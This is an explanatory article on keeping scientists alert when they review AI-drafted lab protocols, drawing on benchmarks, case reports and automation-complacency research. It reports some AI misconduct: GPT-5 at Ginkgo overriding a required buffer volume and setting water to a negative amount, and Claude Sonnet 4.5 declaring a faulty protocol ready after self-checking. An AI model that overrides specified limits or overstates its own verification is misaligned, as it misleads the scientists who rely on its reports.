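# Keeping scientists vigilant when reviewing AI-generated experimental protocols

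## What does reviewing an AI-written protocol involve, and how can attention fail?

A laboratory protocol is the written, step-by-step procedure for an experiment. It lists the materials and quantities, the order of steps, conditions such as temperatures and times, and the controls, which are extra samples that let a scientist judge whether a result is real. Scientists have long written protocols themselves or adapted them from colleagues, kit leaflets and published methods. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft them too. The scientist then has to review the draft and approve, correct or reject it before anyone runs the experiment.

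Reviewing a protocol is probably easier than writing one most of the time, but it becomes difficult when the draft is wrong. A good drafting system makes few errors, so reviewers mostly read pages that need no fixing, and people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. Psychologists have studied this weakness since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch instruments. Almost none of their experiments used laboratory protocols, so applying the findings to protocol review requires extrapolation, sometimes a lot of it.

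### From request to bench

In the simplest arrangement, one tool drafts the protocol and one person reads it. Opentrons, a maker of pipetting robots, offers a web tool called OpentronsAI. The user picks a scientific application, instruments and labware from forms, describes the liquids and steps in plain words, and gets back a protocol as a Python program for the company's Flex robot. The user can then use a chat window to ask for changes or have the tool simulate the protocol to look for errors. Opentrons warns users that the tool can make mistakes and tells them to review every protocol before running it, but the warning includes no advice on what to look for.

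Opentrons also provides a viewer, described in its *Protocol Visualization*, for the older OT-2 robot. It shows the protocol's steps on the left, a picture of the robot's deck in the middle, and hardware details on the right. A scientist can step through an AI-written protocol there and fix errors before the first run.

Other systems check the draft automatically before it reaches the scientist. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that written protocols often contain wrong parameters, missing steps or vague instructions, and that software that turns them straight into robot commands can produce "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment". In its "protocol firewall", an AI agent marks suspicious passages and proposes the smallest repair that would fix them. A validation step then compares the repaired text with the original to confirm that the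 repair fixes the defect and changes nothing else. If validation fails, the system tries the repair again, up to 12 times, before classing the protocol as unresolved. The firewall records each change with the evidence for it, and leaves any ambiguity that the evidence cannot settle for a person to resolve.

After such a firewall has checked a protocol, the reviewer receives a cleaner version, a log of changes and perhaps a few open questions. This helps, but it also draws the reviewer's attention to the log and the questions. Any defect the firewall missed will be elsewhere, in text that has already passed a check.

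### What scientists still check by hand

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, has published an unusually detailed account of how this works in practice. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a February 2026 preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six months in which GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using cell extract instead of living cells.

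Ginkgo staff wrote the robots' protocols, and GPT-5 decided what went into each well of a 384-well plate. A schema, or set of machine-readable rules, was then used to check every design for plate layout, controls, number of replicates, permitted volumes and available reagents. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. Staff prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and tested by hand whether stock solutions formed precipitates and whether the dispenser handled them accurately. *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026) recounts that staff corrected the stock concentrations when early plates gave erratic results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also lists protocol improvements and reagent handling as work that still required human oversight.

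Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of 480 plates, and caught both flaws only after the robots had run the plates. In one design, the model overrode the required volume of a base buffer to make room for more reagents, and the reactions exceeded the specified 20 µL. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this error from recurring. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanoliters to microliters by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so every well contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

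Two in 480 is about 0.4%, which is impressive but better read as a minimum. A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice, but a plate with one reagent at half the intended concentration would look like an ordinary poor recipe.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a second account of what was probably the overfilled plate. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, recalls that the model made room for extra reagents by setting the amount of water to a negative number. Technicians at Ginkgo saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If this was the same plate, they caught the fault before the run and let it through.

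*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes VERID, a comparable system built by Google. The software keeps a digital twin of the bench, a continuously updated model of the robot arm's position, the volume and reagent in each well, and the stock of pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks for collisions, tips that would draw up air, and containers that do not match. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review sequences, check experimental plans and supervise the robot.

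In these systems, software checks whatever someone could write down as a rule in advance, and people check the rest, including some physical problems. Anthropic, whose Model Hardware Standard lets AI agents operate laboratory instruments, reports that its model Claude treated errors from foaming protein samples as software bugs until researchers at the drug company Genentech guided it to recognize them as physical failures. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field. The interviewees thought AI could not match tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people find hard to put into words and therefore rarely write down. A model trained on text has had little chance to learn this knowledge, so a reviewer has to supply it.

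### A PCR draft with three faults

A reviewer's task is easier to see in a routine procedure such as PCR (the polymerase chain reaction), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. Each tube needs template DNA, which differs from sample to sample, and the same set of other ingredients: buffer, nucleotides, a polymerase enzyme, and two primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. Scientists combine these shared ingredients in one "master mix" and divide it among the tubes.

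Suppose an AI system drafts a PCR protocol for 24 samples. Each tube should hold 20 µL of master mix and 5 µL of template. The draft has three faults: it calculates the master mix for only 20 reactions, sets the annealing temperature at 68 °C, and omits a no-template control.

The first fault is a mismatch between the recipe table and the sample list. The table gives amounts for 400 µL of mix, enough for 20 reactions at 20 µL each, but the 24 samples need 480 µL. A reviewer who checks the table line by line will find no error, because each amount per reaction is correctly multiplied by 20. The error appears only when the reviewer compares the 20 in the table with the 24 in the sample list, which may be a page away. Among the defects Li and colleagues build into test protocols is this kind of mismatch, between the number of samples prepared and the number that reagents are later used for.

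Checking the annealing temperature takes outside knowledge. Annealing is the cooling step at which primers attach to the template. The reviewer has to know that the right temperature depends on the primers and the enzyme, and needs the primer sequences and the enzyme's name. A rough estimate of a short primer's melting temperature, in degrees Celsius, is 2 × (number of A and T bases) + 4 × (number of G and C bases). A primer with ten of each gives 2 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 60 °C. With ordinary Taq polymerase, a scientist would start about 5 degrees lower, at 55 °C. At 68 °C, few of these primers would stay attached, and the reaction would make little or no product. But 68 °C can still look plausible, because it could be right for longer primers or another enzyme.

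To catch the third fault, the reviewer must notice that the no-template control is missing. This control is a tube with all the PCR ingredients except the template DNA, which is replaced with water. If that tube yields a product, stray DNA has contaminated the reagents. Every line of a draft can be correct even when the control is missing, so the reviewer has to check the draft against their own list of the controls that a PCR requires.

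The faults also interact. A reviewer who changes the mix from 20 reactions to 24 and then adds the control has 25 tubes but only enough mix for 24. With the usual allowance of about 10% for liquid lost in pipetting, the right total is 550 µL, enough for 27.5 reactions.

The errors also differ in how they come to light if the reviewer misses them. When the mix runs out at the twenty-first tube, the scientist knows at once. The wrong temperature wastes an afternoon and gives a blank result, which the scientist may blame on bad DNA. The missing control may never come to light, because the samples give a product and the result looks like a success, though nobody can tell whether contamination produced it. Google's team had a similar problem when VERID screened molecules for binding to the protein myoglobin. According to 张, the system at one stage counted a molecule as an improvement, and it became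 clear only after controls were added that the molecule was not really recognizing its target.

Automatic checks would catch some of these faults. Software that tracks volumes, as VERID does, should flag the shortage of mix. A schema that requires controls, like the one at Ginkgo, would reject a layout without them. The annealing temperature would probably pass both, unless the software also had the primer sequences and a rule for checking the temperature against them.

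### Words for failing attention

Research on people who supervise machines has a settled vocabulary, and most of it transfers to the PCR draft without strain.

| Term | Meaning | How it would appear in protocol review |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long period | The reviewer still compares reaction counts with sample lists in the fortieth draft of the week |
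| Vigilance decrement | The fall in detection as time on a monitoring task goes on | The reviewer catches a wrong buffer concentration at 9:00 and passes the same mistake at 10:30 |
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants | After a month of clean drafts, the reviewer stops recalculating master mixes |
| Automation bias | Giving an automated system's output more weight than other available evidence | The primer data sheet points to 55 °C, the draft has 68 °C, and the reviewer goes with the draft |
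| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automated aid did not point it out | The checking software marks nothing, and the reviewer overlooks the absent control |
| Commission error | Accepting or acting on automated advice that is wrong | The software proposes a wrong "correction" to a dilution, and the reviewer accepts it |
| Out of the loop | The state of a person who has lost track of a task because automation has been doing it | The reviewer no longer knows why the draft uses this enzyme, because the AI chose it three versions ago |
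| Situation awareness | Knowing the current state of a system, what it means and what will happen next | The reviewer knows that the draft makes 400 µL of mix, that 24 tubes need 480 µL, and that the last four will stay empty |

An "omission error" is a mistake by the reviewer. A step left out of the protocol is a "missing step", which a reviewer can overlook with or without an automated aid.

Research on the vigilance decrement goes back to experiments that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. To imitate the long watches of wartime radar operators, he built a large blank clock face with a pointer that moved in small jumps, about one a second. At rare and irregular moments the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and detection dropped noticeably after about half an hour. That figure is a poor guide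 to how long someone can usefully read protocols, because a wrong temperature stays on the page, while participants had only an instant to see a double jump.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied process control, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for rare failures and stepping in when they happen. Automation therefore tends to give people the same kind of watching task as Mackworth's subjects, which people do badly. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also lose the skill they need to step in, so they need more training than before. In protocol review, scientists who have stopped writing PCR set-ups still have to spot the faulty ones.

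The argument is about industrial plants and rests more on reasoning than on measurement. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies it to AI in laboratories. It adds a point from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, that as an AI system becomes more capable and adaptive, people find its limits harder to understand and their situation awareness suffers. Berkeley's A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, provides an example of someone out of the loop. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that work there through the night, with an alert sent to a sleeping graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills. The student logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem in an experiment that has run unwatched for hours.

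Not everyone who works with these systems feels sidelined. In Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says she used to rush the design of experiments to leave time for pipetting, and now spends longer on design because robots do the pipetting overnight. She gained this time for careful thought by handing over manual work. A scientist who also hands over the drafting of the protocol is left only with reviewing it.

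*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, is the best-known attempt to link complacency and bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors when the aid is imperfect. It also affects experts and occurs in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. They concluded that complacency and bias overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention when using automation.

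This evidence predates language models and comes from other kinds of automation and decision aids. If the findings hold for protocols, a one-line instruction to review the draft will change little, and adding a second reader may not help either.

The complacency finding also fits a little awkwardly with Mackworth's result, because his observers missed signals when they had nothing else to do, while complacency appears in people with too much to do. A scientist who reads AI drafts all morning resembles Mackworth's observers. One who approves a draft between two cell-culture passages, with a timer running, is closer to the overloaded operator. A lighter schedule might help the second scientist but would do nothing for the first.

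### Three reasons for a missed error

When a faulty protocol gets past a reviewer, the cause is usually one of the following:

- The reviewer did not look.
- The reviewer looked but trusted the draft.
- The reviewer lacked the knowledge to recognize the fault.

Spotting an error in the master mix volume only requires counting, which every reviewer can do, so a miss nearly always means that nobody compared the number of samples in the sample list with the number in the recipe table. Fatigue, a busy day, a long run of drafts without errors, or a layout that puts the list and the table on different pages can all cause this.

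Trust in the AI is the bigger problem with the annealing temperature. A reviewer may well notice that 68 °C seems high, then dismiss this correct doubt by supposing that the AI had a reason, perhaps an enzyme that works at higher temperatures. A new student who has never learned that the annealing temperature depends on the primers may see nothing odd in the same line, however carefully they read it.

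The missing control can slip through for any of the three reasons, and afterwards the approved protocol looks the same whichever it was.

These failures need different remedies. Shorter sessions and a better layout get reviewers to look. Having reviewers work out a value before they see the AI's figure might protect against misplaced trust. If a reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge, the protocol needs to include the missing information or go to a different reviewer.

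A laboratory can learn a good deal about why a reviewer missed an error by taking them back to the step and asking, in neutral words, what the value should be. A reviewer who cannot answer lacked the knowledge to catch the error. If the reviewer answers correctly, the laboratory still needs to find out whether they looked at the value during the review, and a record of which files they opened or a note made at the time can help. The reviewer's memory is unreliable, since people who skimmed a page often believe that they read it.

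These reasons also affect one another. Trusting a draft gives a scientist a reason not to check it, which is much of what Parasuraman and Manzey mean by overlap. A scientist new to a method has some grounds for trusting the AI's judgment over their own. Relying on automation can also leave scientists knowing less. Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists who enter laboratories where machines already do the routine work and may never learn how a pipette feels when something is off, or when to doubt an automated result.

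## What errors do AI-written protocols contain, and how many do experts catch?

Laboratories do not appear to have published any count of the errors in the AI drafts they receive. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. In some, researchers plant errors in sound protocols and count how many a model finds. In others, models write or adapt a procedure. Scientists have taken a few of these tests, and their scores are the best available guide to how many errors a careful expert can find.

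### Four types of error

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a benchmark alongside LabCompiler, the system whose "firewall" repairs drafts before a scientist sees them. They inserted one defect into each of a set of sound public protocols. Each defect had to change the experiment but leave the altered sentence plausible. The test set has 2,000 protocols, 500 for each of four types of error.

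| Error type | Example from the benchmark | A similar fault in routine work | What the reviewer has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced parameter or reagent | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | A buffer recipe with potassium chloride in place of sodium chloride | One line, plus knowledge of the right value |
| Deleted critical step | No quenching before labeled cells are washed | No medium to neutralize the trypsin after it has detached the cells | The whole procedure, plus knowledge of what each step needs |
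| Inconsistency between distant steps | Samples prepared for one number, reagents used for another | A 10× stock made on page 1 and used undiluted on page 3 | Both places, side by side |
| Ambiguous instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 µL | "Dilute the primers before use" | One line |

An ambiguous instruction is confined to one line, and a reviewer who pictures doing the step will usually notice it. A replaced value is also confined to one line, but it can look normal. Scientists often incubate samples at 4 °C, for instance when they leave an antibody on overnight, so the reviewer has to know what this particular incubation is for to see that the temperature is wrong.

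Reviewers need to consider the whole protocol to catch inconsistencies and deleted steps. In the benchmark's example of a deletion, the missing step is quenching, which would have used up the leftover labeling reagent. The wash that follows looks normal, and the reviewer finds the gap only by asking what state the cells should be in by then.

The errors in the earlier PCR draft fit this scheme fairly well. The master mix error was an inconsistency, and the annealing temperature was a replaced parameter. The missing no-template control is harder to classify, because Li and colleagues count a deletion only if a later step depends on the missing one, and no later PCR step depends on the control. The benchmark leaves out errors of this kind, which are probably common in real drafts.

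The AI scores give a rough idea of which types of defect are hard to identify. Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in July 2026, named the right type for 79% of replaced values and 78% of deleted steps, but for only 54% of inconsistencies and 47% of ambiguous instructions. Every protocol had a defect of one of these four types, so guessing would score about 25%. The low score for ambiguity is odd, since one would expect it to be the easiest type to see. This is possibly because protocols are full of vague phrases that scientists accept, such as "mix gently", and it is hard to tell which one matters.

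Identifying a defect and fixing it also turned out to be different skills. Li and colleagues scored each repair from 0 to 100 against a reference correction. Opus 5's repairs averaged 61 for replaced values but only 39 for deleted steps. A model may well correctly report that a step is missing but propose the wrong step, so a reviewer who accepts the fix without reading it risks a commission error.

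Planted errors are tidier than natural ones, so Li and colleagues built a second set from protocols by student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition whose teams publish their work online. Experts marked the students' errors, sorted them into the same four types and wrote corrections, which produced 259 cases. They kept a protocol only if they could identify one main error and defend a correction for it. The set therefore leans toward clear-cut errors and can't be used to estimate how often errors occur.

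The AI systems had more trouble classifying natural errors, which students had made in their own protocols, than planted ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model on which LabCompiler runs, averaged 51% on the planted errors and 44% on the students' errors. LabCompiler scored 54% on the students' errors, and 77% once it could consult 400 worked examples. AI systems may make different mistakes from students, though.

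### What models get wrong when they write or adapt protocols

AI drafts often omit a step that a later step depends on. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) had six AI models turn a plain-English PCR procedure into commands for a set of laboratory robots. Five models left out the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before a robot arm put a plate into them, and only GPT-5 included them. Each command in the faulty drafts was valid on its own, but the arm would have driven the plate into a closed lid. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may no longer make this mistake.

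How the models handled corrections will probably be of more lasting use to reviewers. When a simulator reported a collision with a closed lid, two of the models fixed that instance but left the same mistake elsewhere in the protocol. At the planning stage, several models given three rounds to improve a draft added redundant steps, scaled volumes to impractical levels, or changed parts that had been correct. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore check for the same error elsewhere, and should reread a revised draft in full.

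An AI system's assurance that it has checked its own work deserves little weight. With the simulator turned off, Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would have put two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to look for mistakes, the model found the conflict and moved the first plate, which then blocked the second. It found and fixed that too, then declared the protocol ready. The protocol still left the lids closed and used plate orientations that would have caused a collision.

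The simulator missed errors too. It tracked collisions and missing objects but not chemistry, and it passed a protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that left out peeling the seal off the plate before the fluorescence reading, an error a researcher caught.

AI-generated protocols may also contain invented details when the AI works from its own knowledge, according to *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*. The laboratory described in the paper had its system write from narrated videos of the procedure instead, and human raters gave the results an average of 4.1 out of 5. To a reviewer, an invented incubation time looks much like a replaced parameter, because both are specific, plausible numbers in otherwise ordinary lines.

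The best evidence for newer models comes from Benchling, a company whose software many biologists use to record their experiments. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own work. Scientists typically make such changes because they have a different instrument, want to use a reagent they already have, or need to tune an incubation time, according to Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* The team used the differences to write 149 tasks, each with a weighted list of points that a good answer must cover, including the later steps that a change affects. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed every task.

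Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even when Sivakumar and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts, the top model missed about a quarter of the points. The models were better at reasoning from results to a conclusion than at answering questions that depended on tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the most likely cause.

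Missing 41% of the points does not mean that 41% of a draft is wrong, because the team deliberately chose hard tasks and much of the loss may be omissions. No scientists took the test for comparison, and another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did the grading. The tasks still suggest where a reviewer should look for errors after asking for a change. For example, if a scientist asks an AI system to adapt a cell-culture protocol from a 10 cm dish to a six-well plate, the draft may reduce the medium correctly but leave the trypsin volume and the number of cells unchanged.

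A protocol can also be correct in every line and still be for the wrong experiment. In *LabBench*, released by the company Gamow Labs in September 2026, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 real decision points and scored the agents' next steps against the laboratory's decisions. (LabBench is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench discussed below.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something is and 21% on criteria about choosing or ranking. None of the agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to do first.

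One task concerned an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments for sequencing. All five agents picked the condition with the larger main peak, at 238 base pairs, and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside it. The laboratory had picked the condition with the cleaner result, at 210 base pairs. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to judge the whole size distribution, it chose the laboratory's condition. They tried such hints on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, and all five answers became correct. These results come from one run per task, by a company that offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, and a well-aimed hint supplies part of the answer. Still, they suggest that a pointed question from the reviewer can improve a model's answer more than a general request to check the protocol.

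### How many errors do experts find?

The highest human score comes from ProtocolQA, the protocol part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research questions. Each question describes a protocol with a planted error and the disappointing result it produced, and the test-taker must pick the right fix from a list. Li and colleagues give the human score as 79%. Test-takers could decline to answer, and they answered 91% of the questions and got 87% of those right. The best 2024 model in the same comparison scored 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol now scores 83% and LabCompiler 86%, both above the human score.

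Recognizing the right fix in a list is evidently much easier than coming up with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on 108 ProtocolQA questions that the company had made open-ended. The 79% on the multiple-choice version came from different people, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large, and OpenAI called the errors in the protocols "egregious".

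OpenAI also built a harder test, TroubleshootingBench, to measure tacit knowledge. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that introduced a subtle or realistic mistake in execution, such as poor homogenization technique, and described the resulting failure. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

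BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, is closer to protocol review. It covers 11 techniques, including PCR and cell transfection. The test-taker gets a protocol that contains harmless changes and a mistake that would ruin the experiment, and has to find the mistake. Experts found it about 38% of the time.

| Test | What the test-taker gets | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Faulty protocol, failed result, list of fixes | 79% | GPT-5.6 Sol 83%, LabCompiler 86% (2026) |
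| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Faulty protocol, failed result | Median 42% | All tested models below 42% (August 2025) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Unpublished protocol with a subtle mistake, failed result | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | All tested models below 36.4% (August 2025) |
| BioLP-bench | Protocol with one fatal mistake among harmless changes | About 38% | Four open models 12.5% to 25.0% (May 2026) |

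The AI scores in the lower three rows are a poor guide to how current models perform. OpenAI's scores are more than a year old, and the BioLP-bench figures, from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), cover only open models that were well behind the best. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 37.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking on its *BioLP-Bench* page, about the same as the experts' score.

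Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, replaced ProtocolQA with ProtocolQA2, which has 125 open questions on longer and more complex protocols, some of them supplied as PDFs. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports scores on ProtocolQA2 of 63.2% for its own system, ProtoPilot, 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro with tools and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Scientists scored a median of 42% on the open version of ProtocolQA, which is easier. The two tests have different questions, but the best current models are probably at least as good as a typical PhD scientist at explaining why a written protocol failed.

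Reviewers may be less knowledgeable about published, widely used methods than the AI system that wrote the draft. Their advantages are tacit knowledge, local facts such as which enzyme is in the freezer, and details of the experiment that nobody put into the request.

### What the test scores leave out

Someone taking one of these tests knows that the protocol contains an error. In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, they also know the symptom, which narrows the search. If they are told that a PCR gave no product, they can go straight to the primers, the polymerase and the temperatures. A scientist reviewing an AI draft has no specific reason to suspect an error in it, and no result to reason from because nobody has run the protocol yet.

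Errors are also far more common in the tests than at work. Every question contains one, so careful checking is always rewarded. None of the human scores includes a false alarm rate. A reviewer who objected to five sound steps in every draft would soon exasperate colleagues, but could still do well on BioLP-bench by naming the faulty step there. Automatic checkers such as *BioPRM* (2026) judge a protocol step by step, so they have to classify correct steps as well as wrong ones.

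For these reasons, the scores probably overstate what experts would catch in ordinary review. Other features of the tests tend to lower the scores. Test-takers read strangers' protocols, sometimes for techniques they seldom use, in short sessions that are usually paid, and none of their own samples depend on the answer. A cell biologist who reviews a passaging protocol for their own cell line knows how those cells behave and will lose a week if the culture dies. But that scientist also has a clear idea of what the protocol should contain, and may read what they expect instead of what is on the page.

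The grading also lowers scores. A failed experiment usually has several possible causes, and an expert who names a reasonable one gets no credit if the question-writer had a different one in mind. Laurent and colleagues had a related problem with AI models, which tend to suggest several changes at once, so they added an instruction to return only one important error. Part of the 63.6% that even a strong expert lost on TroubleshootingBench must come from giving a sensible answer that wasn't the expected one.

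There seems to be no published study in which scientists reviewed draft protocols without knowing that some contained errors. Experiments that hide errors in journal manuscripts come closer, but their reviewers are judging finished research.

### How much is knowledge and how much is attention?

A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Let *k* be the share of errors that a reviewer could identify if told to look for one, and *a* the share of those that the same reviewer would notice in ordinary work. Then

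detection rate = *k* × *a*

Suppose a reviewer knows enough to recognize a fraction *k* of the errors in a protocol, and notices a fraction *a* of those. Out of every 100 errors, the reviewer misses 100 × (1 − *k*) through lack of knowledge and 100 × *k* × (1 − *a*) through lack of attention. If *k* is 0.42, the median score on open-ended ProtocolQA, the reviewer misses 58 errors through lack of knowledge and at most 42 through lack of attention. If *a* is 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, the reviewer misses about 13 through lack of attention and finds 29.

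For a familiar method, by contrast, inattention causes more misses than ignorance. A scientist who has run the same PCR for years might recognize 95% of its possible errors. With *a* still at 0.7, they would miss 5 errors in 100 through ignorance and 28 or 29 through inattention, so extra training would help them very little.

The 0.42 reflects carelessness as well as gaps in knowledge. But if the 19 scientists had known nearly all the fixes and missed some by accident, they would have missed different ones, and the majority answer would nearly always have been right. OpenAI reports a consensus score of only 54%, so unless many of the questions were flawed, most of the scientists lacked the same knowledge. A bigger worry is that explaining why an experiment failed is harder than judging a single line of a protocol. A scientist may know that 68 °C is too hot for a pair of primers and still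 blame the polymerase when asked why the reaction failed. For simple faults, *k* is therefore probably well above 0.42.

Whether an error is caught depends as much on its type as on the reviewer. Reviewers who miss inconsistencies have nearly always failed to pay attention, as with the master mix. The same is true of ambiguous instructions, except those that only an experienced person would recognize as dangerous. Catching replaced values and deleted steps depends first on knowledge. An experiment with LabCompiler shows the same pattern in automated checking. Li and colleagues compared a single pass over each protocol with repeated rounds of checking and repair. The extra rounds raised the repair score by 10.4 points for inconsistencies but by only 1.7 for deleted steps. Rechecking helps when the error is visible in the text, but it does little to reveal a missing step that the reader doesn't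 know is needed.

On this evidence, lack of knowledge probably explains more than half of the errors that reviewers miss in unfamiliar or specialized protocols. Inattention probably explains most of the errors they miss in the PCR set-ups, buffers and cell passages that they do every week. These are estimates from tests that measured only knowledge (*k*). Nobody has measured attention (*a*) in protocol review, so the evidence on it has to come from other kinds of work.

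## What do process-plant control rooms show about people who supervise automation?

Operators in refineries and nuclear power stations spend most of a shift watching computers run the plant, and step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied them for decades, partly because their mistakes can be catastrophic and partly because power companies own full-scale simulators where crews can safely respond to simulated faults, such as a broken valve.

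*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), a paper on process control, describes one role that automation leaves to people as "passive information processor", someone who follows what a computer is doing and accepts or rejects it. A protocol reviewer does more or less the same. Kaber and Endsley thought people were badly suited to the role. Someone who only agrees or disagrees does no planning and makes few decisions, so they understand less of what is going on, and they need that understanding when the computer goes wrong.

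Researchers still disagree about how large this effect is, and about whether experts suffer from it at all.

### Where a protocol-writing AI sits on the scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that automation can take over into four stages, roughly in the order a person would do them.

| Stage | In a control room | In preparing a PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors collect temperatures and pressures | The AI finds a published method and the primer sequences |
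| Analyzing it | Software works out that the readings suggest a leak | The AI estimates the primers' melting temperature |
| Choosing an action | Software recommends closing a valve | The AI picks the enzyme and sets the annealing temperature |
| Carrying it out | Software closes the valve | A robot or a scientist pipettes |

Automation can do more or less of each stage. At the third stage, for instance, software might list several options, propose one and wait for approval, or act unless someone vetoes the action. A system's degree of automation rises when it takes on later stages or does more within a stage. These degrees are only ranked, so researchers can say that one system is more automated than another but not by how much.

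An AI that writes a whole protocol does most of the first three stages. It chooses every quantity, temperature and step, and presents a single finished protocol. This is a high degree of automation even though the scientist makes the final decision. An AI that calculated the primers' melting temperatures and left the scientist to choose the annealing temperature would stop at the second stage.

Kaber and Endsley use a finer scale, with ten levels from manual control to full automation. A draft that a robot carries out after approval is close to their ninth level, "supervisory control", at which the computer develops the options, selects one and carries it out while a person helps with the monitoring. A draft that the scientist carries out by hand does not fit the scale, because the computer does at least some of the physical work at every level except the fully manual one. Working by hand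 may help reviewers a little, because a scientist who sets up the tubes sees the draft a second time and may notice an error they missed during the review.

### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

Experimenters had compared people with and without automation since the 1970s, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) were among the first to test what happens as automation takes over more of the job. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, an older kind of AI that works from written rules, and then the system failed. Those who had left more of the decision to the system had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

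In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They were testing what they called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) explains, the hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

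The experiments measured very different things, and few gave effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked them again by result, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

τ = (*A* − *D*) / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

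Here *A* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and *D* is the number in which it scored lower. *n*₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *n*₂ is the number that differ in score. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and the most automated one scores higher than the other two, which tie. Then *A* is 2 and *D* is 0, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation raised the score and −1 if every increase lowered it.

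The team averaged these values across experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work and, less reliably, a lighter workload, but also with worse performance after a breakdown and lower awareness.

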